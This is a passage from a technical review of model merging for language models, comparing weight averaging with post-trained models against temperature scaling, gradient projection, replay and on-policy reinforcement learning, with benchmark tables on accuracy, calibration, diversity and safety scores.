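| Model | MMLU-Pro, best of nine | MMLU-Pro, λ = 0.5 | GPQA, best of nine | GPQA, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.9 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
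| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.6 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +5.1 | +3.6 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.3 | +1.9 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | −1.2 | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Average | +1.9 | +1.4 | +1.2 | +0.1 |

On MMLU-Pro, the standard error is less than half a point for each score and at most about 0.65 points for the difference between two scores. Four of the seven merges at λ = 0.5 beat both parents by more than twice the latter. The gains for the two larger Gemma models are the most reliable, because their accuracy peaks in the middle of the path and starts falling well before the suspicious jump. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy climbs steadily to 37.8% at λ = 0.9, then drops to 32.8% for the instruction-tuned model. If different conditions caused that drop, the merge may not have beaten its instruction-tuned parent.

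The GPQA gains are not reliable. The published scores are consistent with a total of 1,192 questions, the combined size of three overlapping versions of the test (198, 448 and 546 questions). Only 546 of those questions are distinct, so the standard error is about 2 points. The average lead falls from 1.2 points to 0.1 when the ratio is fixed in advance, as expected if most of the lead came from picking the best score. The Llama merge at λ = 0.7 scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the instruction-tuned model, so its lead over the base is less than one standard error.

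Llama's result on BBH is also weak evidence that merging improves accuracy. The merge at λ = 0.9 scored 51.0% and the instruction-tuned model scored 50.7%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. At λ = 0.5, five of the seven merges scored below the better of their two parent models.

### Does merging help larger models more?

Hu and colleagues conclude that merging becomes more effective as models get larger. The evidence comes mainly from Gemma on MMLU-Pro, where the best merge beat the instruction-tuned model by 0.8 points at 4 billion parameters, 4.4 at 12 billion and 4.1 at 27 billion. The two larger models gained more partly because post-training had lowered their accuracy, leaving a loss to recover, whereas it had raised the 4-billion model's accuracy. The Qwen2.5 models don't show the same trend, with gains of 1.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.1 at 3 billion and 2.8 at 7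 billion.

The experiments extend before-and-after merging to a 27-billion-parameter model, several times larger than those Lin and colleagues used. Post-training still made this larger model badly overconfident. Evidence on how size affects variety is mixed. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning reduced output entropy (a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities) more in larger models, but this pattern did not hold across model families.

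### Does merging make answers more varied?

Hu and colleagues tested variety with a curated subset of NoveltyBench, which collects several answers to each open-ended prompt, counts the distinct ones, and gives a utility score that combines novelty with quality. Some merges of Gemma-3-12B offered a better combination of distinctness and utility than the straight line between the parents. The results appear only as a plot, and only for this model. The utility score also overlaps with distinctness because it already rewards novelty, so a separate quality score would have made the test clearer.

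They also used SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts what share of a group of people will choose each answer to a question. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer should do badly. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned model. The lead over the instruction-tuned model is modest, and the best merge was again chosen by its score on the test itself.

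Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) ran a fairer test in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, choosing the ratio on a separate task. They asked each model for a random digit or letter within a given range, where the valid answers are known and there is no reason to prefer one. They then used that ratio to average pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and had the merged models write jokes, poems and stories.

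They report that averaging the weights raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 6.0%. More than half of the diversity gain came from Qwen's jokes, where diversity more than doubled. In the other eight combinations of model and task, the published changes in diversity range from −9% to +19%.

Their own method, Selective Layer Restoration, did better. It replaces one continuous block of the post-trained model's layers with the pretrained ones. Diversity rose by 42.5%, while quality fell by only 2.1%. The block covered layers 12 to 17 in Llama, counting from 0, and started in the middle of the network or slightly earlier in the other models. Restoring the same number of layers at the input had almost no effect on diversity, although Lin and colleagues had found that the input layers were the best place to recover reward and ability. The best layers to merge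 may therefore depend on what one wants to recover.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 40 questions with many valid answers, such as naming a national park in the United States. Coverage is the share of valid answers that a model gave at least once in 128 attempts. Each table cell shows coverage, then the percentage of correct attempts. The table also includes the post-trained model at a higher sampling temperature.

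| Method | Temperature | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model | 1 | 20.4 / 98.6 | 8.6 / 99.9 | 9.6 / 99.4 |
| Average with the base | 1 | 28.5 / 98.1 | 12.4 / 97.7 | 12.1 / 99.3 |
| Post-trained model | 1.5 | 32.9 / 98.2 | 12.3 / 98.5 | 16.7 / 99.0 |
| Selected layers restored | 1 | 46.1 / 96.8 | 22.6 / 97.8 | 30.7 / 97.8 |

On these questions, raising the temperature to 1.5 gave more coverage than averaging on Llama and Gemma and about the same on Qwen, with nearly equal accuracy. Most users can already change the temperature, and doing so requires no merging. The team used a sampling method that discards very unlikely words, which makes high temperatures safer. Combining averaging with the higher temperature increased coverage further, to 43.8% on Llama.

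### Temperature scaling

The same operation can correct a model's confidence. If $z_i$ is the raw score that the model gives to option $i$, temperature scaling divides every score by $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If a model has 95% confidence in one of two options, $T = 2$ lowers that to 81%. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of questions with known answers. The ranking of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

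On GPQA, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B has an ECE of 0.60 and an accuracy of 34%, which implies an average confidence of about 93%. The merge at λ = 0.5 still has an ECE of 0.27. Temperature scaling with a single temperature can lower the instruction-tuned model's average confidence to match its accuracy on the questions used to fit the temperature. A developer can apply this scaling only to the reported confidence, which leaves the model's answers and instruction-following unchanged.

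Hu and colleagues argue against temperature scaling but did not test it. They object that it can't raise accuracy, needs labelled questions for each task and doesn't improve open-ended writing. They are right about accuracy, which is merging's clearest advantage. The need for labelled data is a drawback if a temperature doesn't carry over from one task to another, and Jin, Wang and colleagues say in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) that it often doesn't. But merging also needs labelled data if someone picks λ by how well the merged model scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a method that recalibrates a post-trained model without labels, using the confidence of its pretrained base.

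Results from question answering are more favorable to temperature scaling. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that fitting a single temperature consistently improved calibration and beat more flexible corrections.

Temperature scaling may not help to decide which answers to withhold, and ECE does not measure this limit. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied temperature scaling to a model's stated confidence on medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 48, which compressed confidences from a range of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to 62%. The order of the answers by confidence stayed the same, so withholding the least confident ones worked no better than before.

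Merging changes the weights, so it could change that order and give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. ECE can't detect this, and Hu and colleagues report no measure that can. The most useful test would be to fit a temperature to each of two models, the instruction-tuned model and a merge at λ = 0.9, then check on new questions which model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

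## When does merging damage safety training or the text itself?

Developers use preference training partly to make a model refuse harmful requests. A pretrained base model has had no such training, so averaging its weights with the trained model's may produce a model that refuses less. Merging can also damage the writing, making some answers repetitive or incoherent while the average score holds steady or rises. Researchers have found signs of both problems, but few of their tests measure refusals directly. Merging can also add safety training to a model that lacks it.

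### Averaging with the base

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu and colleagues ran two safety tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, each merged with its own pretrained base. ToxiGen deals with hateful statements about minority groups, and a higher score is safer. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, so a lower score is safer.

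| λ | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
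| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The first step back towards the base model removes most of the ToxiGen gain from post-training. At λ = 0.9, the Gemma merge keeps about a third of the gain and the Qwen merge keeps none. This is a reason not to adopt 0.9 without further safety tests, even though it looked like a good ratio for accuracy and calibration because the Gemma merge lost less than a point on instruction-following.

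However, the size of the drop is uncertain. It occurs between the last merge and the released model, where some calibration and instruction-following scores also jumped, and different evaluation conditions could explain part of it. Gemma's constant score of about 43 from the base to λ = 0.5 is also suspicious. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but they ran their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, whose standard ToxiGen task requires the model to label statements as hateful or not. A model that always gave the same label would get a constant score like this one. In that case, the low scores would reflect a failure to do the labelling task rather than toxic writing.

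The WMDP scores changed much less. Every Gemma merge scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than its base, and the Qwen merges from λ = 0.4 upwards also beat theirs. Many of these merges also scored higher than their bases on MMLU-Pro, so the likely cause is a general improvement on exam questions.

Hu and colleagues conclude that no merge is less safe than the public base model. The scores don't quite support this, because most merges score slightly worse than the base on WMDP, and every Qwen merge scores 1.0 to 2.5 points worse on ToxiGen. These differences are small, and some may be noise. Their argument that any merge must be at least as safe as its base is a bigger problem. A base model is hard to use because it follows instructions poorly. A merge might follow instructions much better but still refuse very little, which could make it more dangerous than either parent. They also overlook accidental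 harm. If a developer replaces a chat model with a merge, users lose protection they had before, even though the base was always available to download.

Neither test measures whether a model refuses a harmful request. WMDP tests what a model knows, and a safe model may know the answer but decline to help. A direct test would send harmful requests to both parents and the merged model, then have a judge read the answers. It should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

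*AlignMerge* (2025) compares how four models answer harmful prompts: a safety expert, a model trained for general usefulness, a plain merge of the two, and a merge that limits movement away from the safety expert. In its examples, the plain merge sometimes leaked technical hints and also did worse on ordinary tasks. These examples are a small selection, so they don't establish how often this happens.

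### One unsafe parent

The same risk arises when merging several specialist models if one of them has poor safety training. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that merging can spread one model's misalignment to the merged model. They propose including alignment-related data when fitting the merge, so that it preserves safety along with other skills. They report that the resulting models did well on both domain expertise and alignment.

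The earlier example with a single weight shows why the data matters. Suppose we merge a medical expert that has no safety training with a safe chat model, and let the weight be the expert's share. Fitting the weight to medical questions alone sets it to 1 and discards the safe model. Giving safety examples equal importance produces an even average. Separate ratios for different layers could do better if medical knowledge and refusals depend on different layers.

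This remedy works only with merging methods that fit their ratios to data. Plain averaging has no such step, but a developer can still include a safety test when choosing λ. The safety examples also need to cover the harms that matter, because fitting ratios to one ability doesn't necessarily preserve others. Lin and colleagues found this when they fitted ratios to reading comprehension.

The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes what appears to be the same study and says it found that a merge of two safety-aligned models can be less safe. But when Motyka and colleagues merged pairs of preference-trained Polish models, safety hardly changed.

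### Adding safety to an expert model

Specialist models often lack safety training, or lose some of it when developers fine-tune them on medical or financial text. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, tried to make such models safer with a method called MergeAlign. They take a specialist model and a general chat model built from the same base model, calculate how each one's weights differ from the base, and add both sets of differences to the base without scaling them down.

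The experts were versions of Llama-3-8B for medicine and finance, and the chat model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Five benchmarks measured skill in each domain. For safety, people wrote 659 red-team prompts to provoke harmful answers, and the table gives the share of answers that a separate model judged safe.

| Model | Medical skill (%) | Medical model, safe answers (%) | Financial skill (%) | Financial model, safe answers (%) |
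|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 51.6 | 22.6 | 68.9 | 22.6 |
| Domain expert | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| General chat model | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
| Expert with ORPO training | 59.8 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 49.6 |
| Expert with DPO training | 59.5 | 39.6 | 70.4 | 35.1 |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |

MergeAlign made both experts almost as safe as the chat model. On BeaverTails, a second set of 3,021 prompts, both merged models gave safe answers over 99% of the time. That test is less informative, since even the untuned base model scored 71%.

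Domain skill fell by an average of only 0.04 points in medicine and 0.4 in finance, but scores on individual tests changed much more. The merged model lost 6.8 points on ConvFinQA, which asks questions about financial reports, a significant loss for anyone who needs a model to analyze such reports. It also lost 5.4 points on recognizing names in text, but gained 8.8 on judging the sentiment of financial news, which offset most of the two losses. In medicine, a gain of 4.6 points on one test offset losses of 2.5 and 2.8 on two others.

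The comparison with ORPO and DPO gives merging an advantage, because Thakkar and colleagues trained the experts on 7,000 preference examples, mostly with LoRA, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct had gone through Meta's full post-training. When they trained all the medical expert's weights with ORPO, safe answers on BeaverTails rose from 81.5% to 89.6%, though medical skill fell by another 1.2 points. The results show that merging with a well-trained chat model works better than a small training run, but not that it beats equally thorough safety training.

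MergeAlign may have been safer than SLERP because it adds the changes at full strength, which keeps the chat model's whole weight difference, whereas averaging keeps only part of it. In a SLERP merge that gave the chat model 70% of the weight, the medical model's safety score was 88.5%, about 10 points below the chat model's. Reducing either model's weight in MergeAlign below 1 also made the results worse. However, full-strength addition doesn't help with the usual alignment tax. If the aligned model was trained from the SFT model, adding both of their weight differences to the base would count the supervised fine-tuning twice.

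With Qwen2.5 models, the method made a code expert safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a mathematics expert both less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Randomly dropping half of the weight differences, as DARE does, helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem. The study's safety tests count only harmful answers, so they can't show whether the medical model now refuses legitimate questions about, say, drug overdoses.

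### Broken text behind a good average

A merged model may write badly even if it refuses harmful requests and passes the ability tests. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found that merging can cause "localized text degeneration" even when overall performance appears to improve. Text degeneration usually means a model repeats itself, loses coherence or produces nonsense. They tested sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and different kinds of post-training, using task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES to interpolate between models and extrapolate beyond them.

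An average score can hide occasional gibberish. Suppose a model's answers average 7.0 out of 10. After merging, 98% of its answers score 7.2, but the other 2% are gibberish and score 1. The average rises to 7.08, so the merged model looks better even though it now fails on one prompt in fifty. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, the problem would show up in just one or two answers.

Multiple-choice tests are even less likely to catch damage to the text. A language model writes one token at a time and uses what it has already written as input, so one bad token can spoil the rest of an answer. Suppose merging raises the chance of such a token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The share of 500-token answers that go wrong would rise from 0.5% to almost 5%, but scores on a test that uses only the probabilities of four options would hardly change.

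Many of the merging results in earlier experiments come from multiple-choice tests or average grades, so Qing and colleagues' finding could apply to them too. A simple check is to generate a few thousand long answers from the merged model and both parents, then count how many contain long repeated passages or reach the length limit. Someone should also read the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, since nonsensical text isn't always repetitive.

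### Going past the aligned model

Nearly all the merges so far have used a λ between 0 and 1. A value above 1 moves past the aligned model in the direction of preference training. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this method ExPO and report that it improves alignment without further training, but Hu and colleagues found that it makes a model collapse. The two results are compatible because the studies mostly extrapolated from different kinds of model pairs and used different ranges of λ.

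ExPO starts with an SFT model and a model that preference training produced from it. Write $\Delta$ for the weight difference between them and $R$ for the reward. For a small further step $\alpha = \lambda - 1$,

$$R(\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \alpha\Delta) \approx R(\theta_{\text{aligned}}) + \alpha\,\nabla R(\theta_{\text{aligned}})\cdot\Delta$$

The last term is the step size times the slope of the reward along the line from the SFT model. If the reward was still rising when training stopped, a small extra step should increase it further. A still-rising reward is plausible because the KL penalty stops preference training short of the highest reward.

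Zheng and colleagues tested twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, using λ from 1.1 to 1.5. They chose λ for each model with a reward model not used in its training, then evaluated the result on separate benchmarks. All twelve models improved on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. The average AlpacaEval gain was 4.4 points before correcting for answer length and 2.1 points after, so about half of the gain came from longer answers. The MT-Bench gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.66, and several were too small to distinguish from noise in the judge's scores.

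One of the twelve was Zephyr-7B-β, which Lin and colleagues had instead merged with its SFT model. Their merge raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 1.2 points, and extrapolating away from the SFT model raised it by 0.9. Both gains are about the size of the standard error. The reward may be nearly flat around this model, in which case merging would be the better choice because it also recovers ability.

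Extrapolation helped most when training had stopped early. Zheng and colleagues trained a Zephyr model with DPO on different shares of the same data. With 20% of the data, extrapolation raised the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 12.9% to 21.3%. The fully trained model scored 17.3% before extrapolation and 20.2% after it. The model trained on 40% of the data reached only 16.6% after extrapolation, and even a small extrapolation step made its answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. The team suspects that training had given this model a bias toward long answers, which extrapolation then amplified. The version published at ACL in July 2025, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, makes a similar claim for a DPO model trained for only 20% of the steps.

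Hu and colleagues instead extrapolated from a pretrained base model through its instruction-tuned version, Gemma-3-12B, so this amplifies the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

| λ | IFEval (%) | MATH, hardest problems (%) | BBH (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 77.1 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 39.8 |
| 1.1 | 75.4 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 38.4 |
| 1.2 | 71.4 | 52.8 | 61.7 | 36.7 |
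| 1.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 57.2 | 29.5 |
| 2.0 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 31.7 | 11.6 |

At λ = 1.1, the losses are between 0.5 and 1.7 points. "Collapse" describes the larger steps well, but ExPO never used a λ as high as 2.0. The two studies overlap between 1.1 and 1.5, and at 1.5 the Gemma model had lost 18 points on instruction-following.

The difference in model pairs can explain this. Zheng and colleagues also extrapolated from a pretrained Mistral-7B through its instruction-tuned version, and the reward fell. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no KL penalty limiting the change, so there is less reason to expect improvement beyond its endpoint. The change from base to instruction-tuned model is probably also much larger than the change from preference training alone. If the first change has a length of 10 and the second a length of 1, then λ = 1.5 moves the weights 5 past the endpoint in the first case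 and 0.5 in the second.

Extrapolation also failed when neither model was known to have been trained from the other. It gave no improvement for two chat models fine-tuned separately from the same base, or for two releases of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 7B. When the two models had different bases, the extrapolated model collapsed.

*Extrapolation Merging* (2025) reports that extrapolation also works after supervised fine-tuning, and uses it to produce several candidates before merging the best two. This conflicts with the Mistral result, but that result came from a single pair. Extrapolation might help a fine-tuning run that stopped early, as it did the DPO model trained on 20% of the data.

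Going past the aligned model could also increase the alignment tax. If the earlier one-weight example has a capability loss of λ² and a reward loss of (1.3 − λ)², moving from λ = 1 to 1.3 removes the last 0.09 of reward loss but raises the capability loss from 1 to 1.69. Zheng and colleagues' models instead scored slightly higher on average on the six benchmarks that PAFT used. But those benchmarks don't include translation or reading comprehension, where losses were largest in the early RLHF experiments, and they don't test refusals.

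Qing and colleagues' warning matters because ExPO's main evidence is average preference scores, which can rise while some answers break down. Researchers could settle the question by taking one model family with public base, SFT and DPO versions and extrapolating along the lines from base to SFT and from SFT to DPO. They would need to match the steps by actual distance as well as by λ, and measure reward, translation, refusals and the share of broken answers at each step.

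## How does merging compare with other ways to limit forgetting?

Averaging partly undoes every change made by preference training, useful or harmful. Several newer methods try to prevent the harmful changes during training. In a 2026 comparison, one such method, gradient projection, kept about as much general ability as averaging and made the models considerably safer, but the researchers did not report tuning the average. Other work from 2025 found that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, so there may be less for merging to recover.

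Few of the recent papers discussed here compare their own methods with merging. In its main results, *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* compares its method only with other ways to select data. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) includes Wortsman and colleagues' weight averaging as a baseline, but for ordinary task training, not preference training.

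### Projecting gradients

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that some of the alignment tax arises because safety updates overlap with directions in weight space that matter for other abilities. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), removes the overlap from each update.

1. Collect a few hundred examples of the abilities to protect. The main experiments used 200 for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness.
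2. For each set, compute the gradient of the model's loss, which is the direction that changes the loss fastest.
3. Compute the safety gradient as usual, then subtract the part that lies along the protected directions.
4. Update the weights with what remains. Recompute the protected directions every 5 updates in DPO and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning.

With one protected direction $u$, scaled to length 1, the safety gradient $g$ becomes

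$$\tilde g = g - (g\cdot u)\,u$$

If $g$ is (3, 4) and $u$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the update doesn't change the first weight. For a small enough step, the loss on the protected examples stays the same. Over a whole training run, the protection is only approximate because the directions change as the weights move. When the team computed the directions only once, a DPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B answered 1.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, about the same as without projection. Recomputing them every five updates raised this to 3.4%.

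Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the inputs to each layer instead of gradients. They run general text through the model and collect these inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$. If training changes a layer's weights $W$ by $\Delta$ and $\Delta K = 0$, then

$$(W+\Delta)K = WK$$

so the layer's output on that text does not change. If this holds in every layer, neither does the model's output. In practice the inputs rarely leave any direction completely unused, so the method allows changes along directions that they barely use. Niu and colleagues report strong safety with almost no loss on seven general benchmarks, and they drop the KL penalty because it pulls the model back towards its less safe starting point.

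Both methods need examples of the abilities to protect, whereas averaging can recover abilities that nobody thought to list. However, the examples may not have to match the abilities closely. Sun and colleagues tried using only 200 school mathematics problems as the protected examples during supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on SimpleQA was 3.4%, compared with 0.8% without projection, and instruction-following also improved. Perhaps safety training mainly makes the model refuse or hedge more often, and protecting almost any direct answers counteracts this. Counting refusals of harmless questions would test that explanation.

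### Averaging against projection

To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both in sequence. For the merging baseline, they linearly averaged each trained model's weights with its weights from before safety training. They also tested LoRA and a form of replay that mixed in 10,000 general examples.

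The table gives results for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The safety score averages four tests of how well the model resists harmful requests. The general score averages six tests: SimpleQA, GPQA, MMLU, IFEval, a test of choosing helpful and honest answers, and a test with misleadingly altered inputs.

| Method | Llama, safety | Llama, general | Qwen, safety | Qwen, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
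| Starting model | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 43.1 | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Average with the starting model | 72.7 | 48.2 | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| LoRA | 80.1 | 32.8 | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| Replay | 69.2 | 48.0 | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| Gradient projection | 80.0 | 47.9 | 87.8 | 55.0 |

Averaging the weights worked reasonably well. On Llama it kept 59% of the safety gain and recovered 82% of the lost general ability, a much better trade-off than the straight line between the model's scores before and after preference training. On Qwen it kept 67% of the safety gain and recovered 53% of the lost ability. Averaging also beat replay on both scores for both models.

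Projection did even better than averaging. Across the six combinations of model and training method, its models were 4 to 16 points safer, and the two methods' general scores were always within a point of each other.

Some of that gap may come from poor tuning. The paper gives no mixing ratio and reports only one merged model for each trained model. With supervised fine-tuning alone, most of the merged model's scores are close to the midpoint between those of the two models it combines, so λ was probably about 0.5. Lin and colleagues' results support a value of about 0.8, which would have kept more of the safety gain and less of the general ability.

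Tuning the average would probably narrow its gap with projection but not close it. On Llama, projection was as safe as ordinary training, so to match it an average would have to recover most of the alignment tax without becoming less safe. On Qwen, if scores follow a straight line between the existing average and the ordinary model, an average as safe as the projected model would score about 52 on the general tests. The average could do better if the scores follow a curve, but it would need 3 more points to match projection.

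The paper's own summary score is less trustworthy than these averages because it is a mean of percentage changes, so a small change in a very low score can affect it greatly. On Llama, projection leads ordinary training by 13 points on that measure. Ordinary training would be ahead without SimpleQA, which contributes 16 points even though the model went only from 0.3% to 3.3% correct.

A model that refused everything would also score high on the safety tests, and the LoRA model may have done this. After both stages of training, the Llama LoRA model scored 10% on GPQA, a four-option test on which guessing gives 25%, so it was probably failing to answer many of the questions. The team trained LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 for the other methods. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, but this one may have been too high, so the result is weak evidence about LoRA in general.

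Both starting models had already gone through their developers' preference training, so the experiment measures how much capability an aligned model loses when it is given more safety training. Most before-and-after merging studies start from an SFT model instead. Yang and colleagues draw the same distinction for their own merges, which balance goals within an already aligned model.

### Replay and choosing the data

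The original training data is rarely available for replay, so *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines approximate replay with a KL penalty. It reports that this reduces forgetting with little extra compute and without weakening the fine-tuning. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) has the model generate the replay data itself.

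Generating the data this way could avoid a problem in Sun and colleagues' results. Their replay data came from UltraFeedback, which contains answers by other models. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama scored 67.4 on MMLU with replay and 70.0 without it, so the replay data may itself have caused some forgetting. The replay examples were also much longer than the safety examples and made up about five-sixths of the tokens, which may be why replay lost so much of the safety gain. A smaller share of replay data might have worked better.

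*Forget About It* (2025) also compares averaging with replay, but on a series of supervised tasks rather than on preferences. Its method repeatedly averages the current model with a fixed checkpoint from an earlier task during fine-tuning. On Qwen3-14B, this gave higher average accuracy than the more complicated methods tested and took less training time than replay. In some other experiments, averaging did no better than replay or a well-tuned alternative.

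One can also reduce forgetting by dropping the preference pairs that cause most of it. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* scores each pair on three features:

- how strongly the starting model already prefers one answer, per token
- how much the two answers differ in length
- how similar the pair's vocabulary is to that of general-ability data

The first feature had the clearest effect on forgetting. The team sorted the pairs by a version of it that counts strong agreement with the human choice as riskier than strong disagreement, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each fifth. Training on the riskiest fifth lowered general ability by 3.5 points, compared with 0.1 for the safest, and the model learned less about the preferences. This makes sense for pairs where the model already agrees, because training on them changes the weights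 without teaching the model much.

The resulting method, BALIGN, trains on the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. The table gives the results for harmlessness on the same Llama model.

| Training data | Loss of general ability (points) | Gain in preference accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| Random 5% | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.9 | 10.8 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data. BALIGN's choice of pairs mainly improved how much the model learned. A merging study should therefore include a run on a small random share of the pairs, since this takes less compute than full training and may remove much of the alignment tax before merging starts.

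Another option is to take smaller training steps. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) limits forgetting by adjusting only the learning rate, without old data or a different training objective.

### What on-policy reinforcement learning leaves to recover

Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just generated. PPO works this way, while supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO use stored answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that on-policy training causes much less forgetting.

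They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models at different settings and compared the fronts, which is a stronger design than most merging studies have. At equal performance on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept nearly all of their performance on six other benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much more, especially when learning mathematics.

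For example, suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 5% of the time and wrong answers the other 35%. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B the same, the model gives A 92% of the time and B 8%. The KL divergence from the old model is ln(1/0.65), or 0.43. If supervised fine-tuning uses only examples that give B, the model moves towards always giving B, where the KL divergence would be ln(1/0.05), or 3.0. Both models end up always correct, but the fine-tuned model has changed far more.

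Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting closely follows the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task's prompts. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the classifier. When the team trained the classifier on supervised labels that kept the KL divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the training answers move the model from its old behavior, and reinforcement learning usually moves it less.

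The weight measurements may also help explain why the DPO adapter in *PAFT* had mostly tiny changes. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse updates in their own reinforcement-learning runs to a 16-bit number format that rounds small changes away. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed the same but their updates were no longer sparse.

Merging therefore has less to recover after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but probably not after DPO. In the chemistry experiment, SimPO, an offline preference method similar to DPO, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, DPO itself lowered Llama's IFEval score from 67 to 41.

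RLHF with a reward model is on-policy, but it can still cause forgetting. PPO made InstructGPT worse at reading and translation, and rejection sampling did the same to Lin and colleagues' model. This is probably because a right-or-wrong reward can't increase once the answers are correct, whereas a reward model's score usually can. Training against a reward model can therefore keep changing the model for as long as it runs, as happened in Ramé and colleagues' run without a KL penalty.

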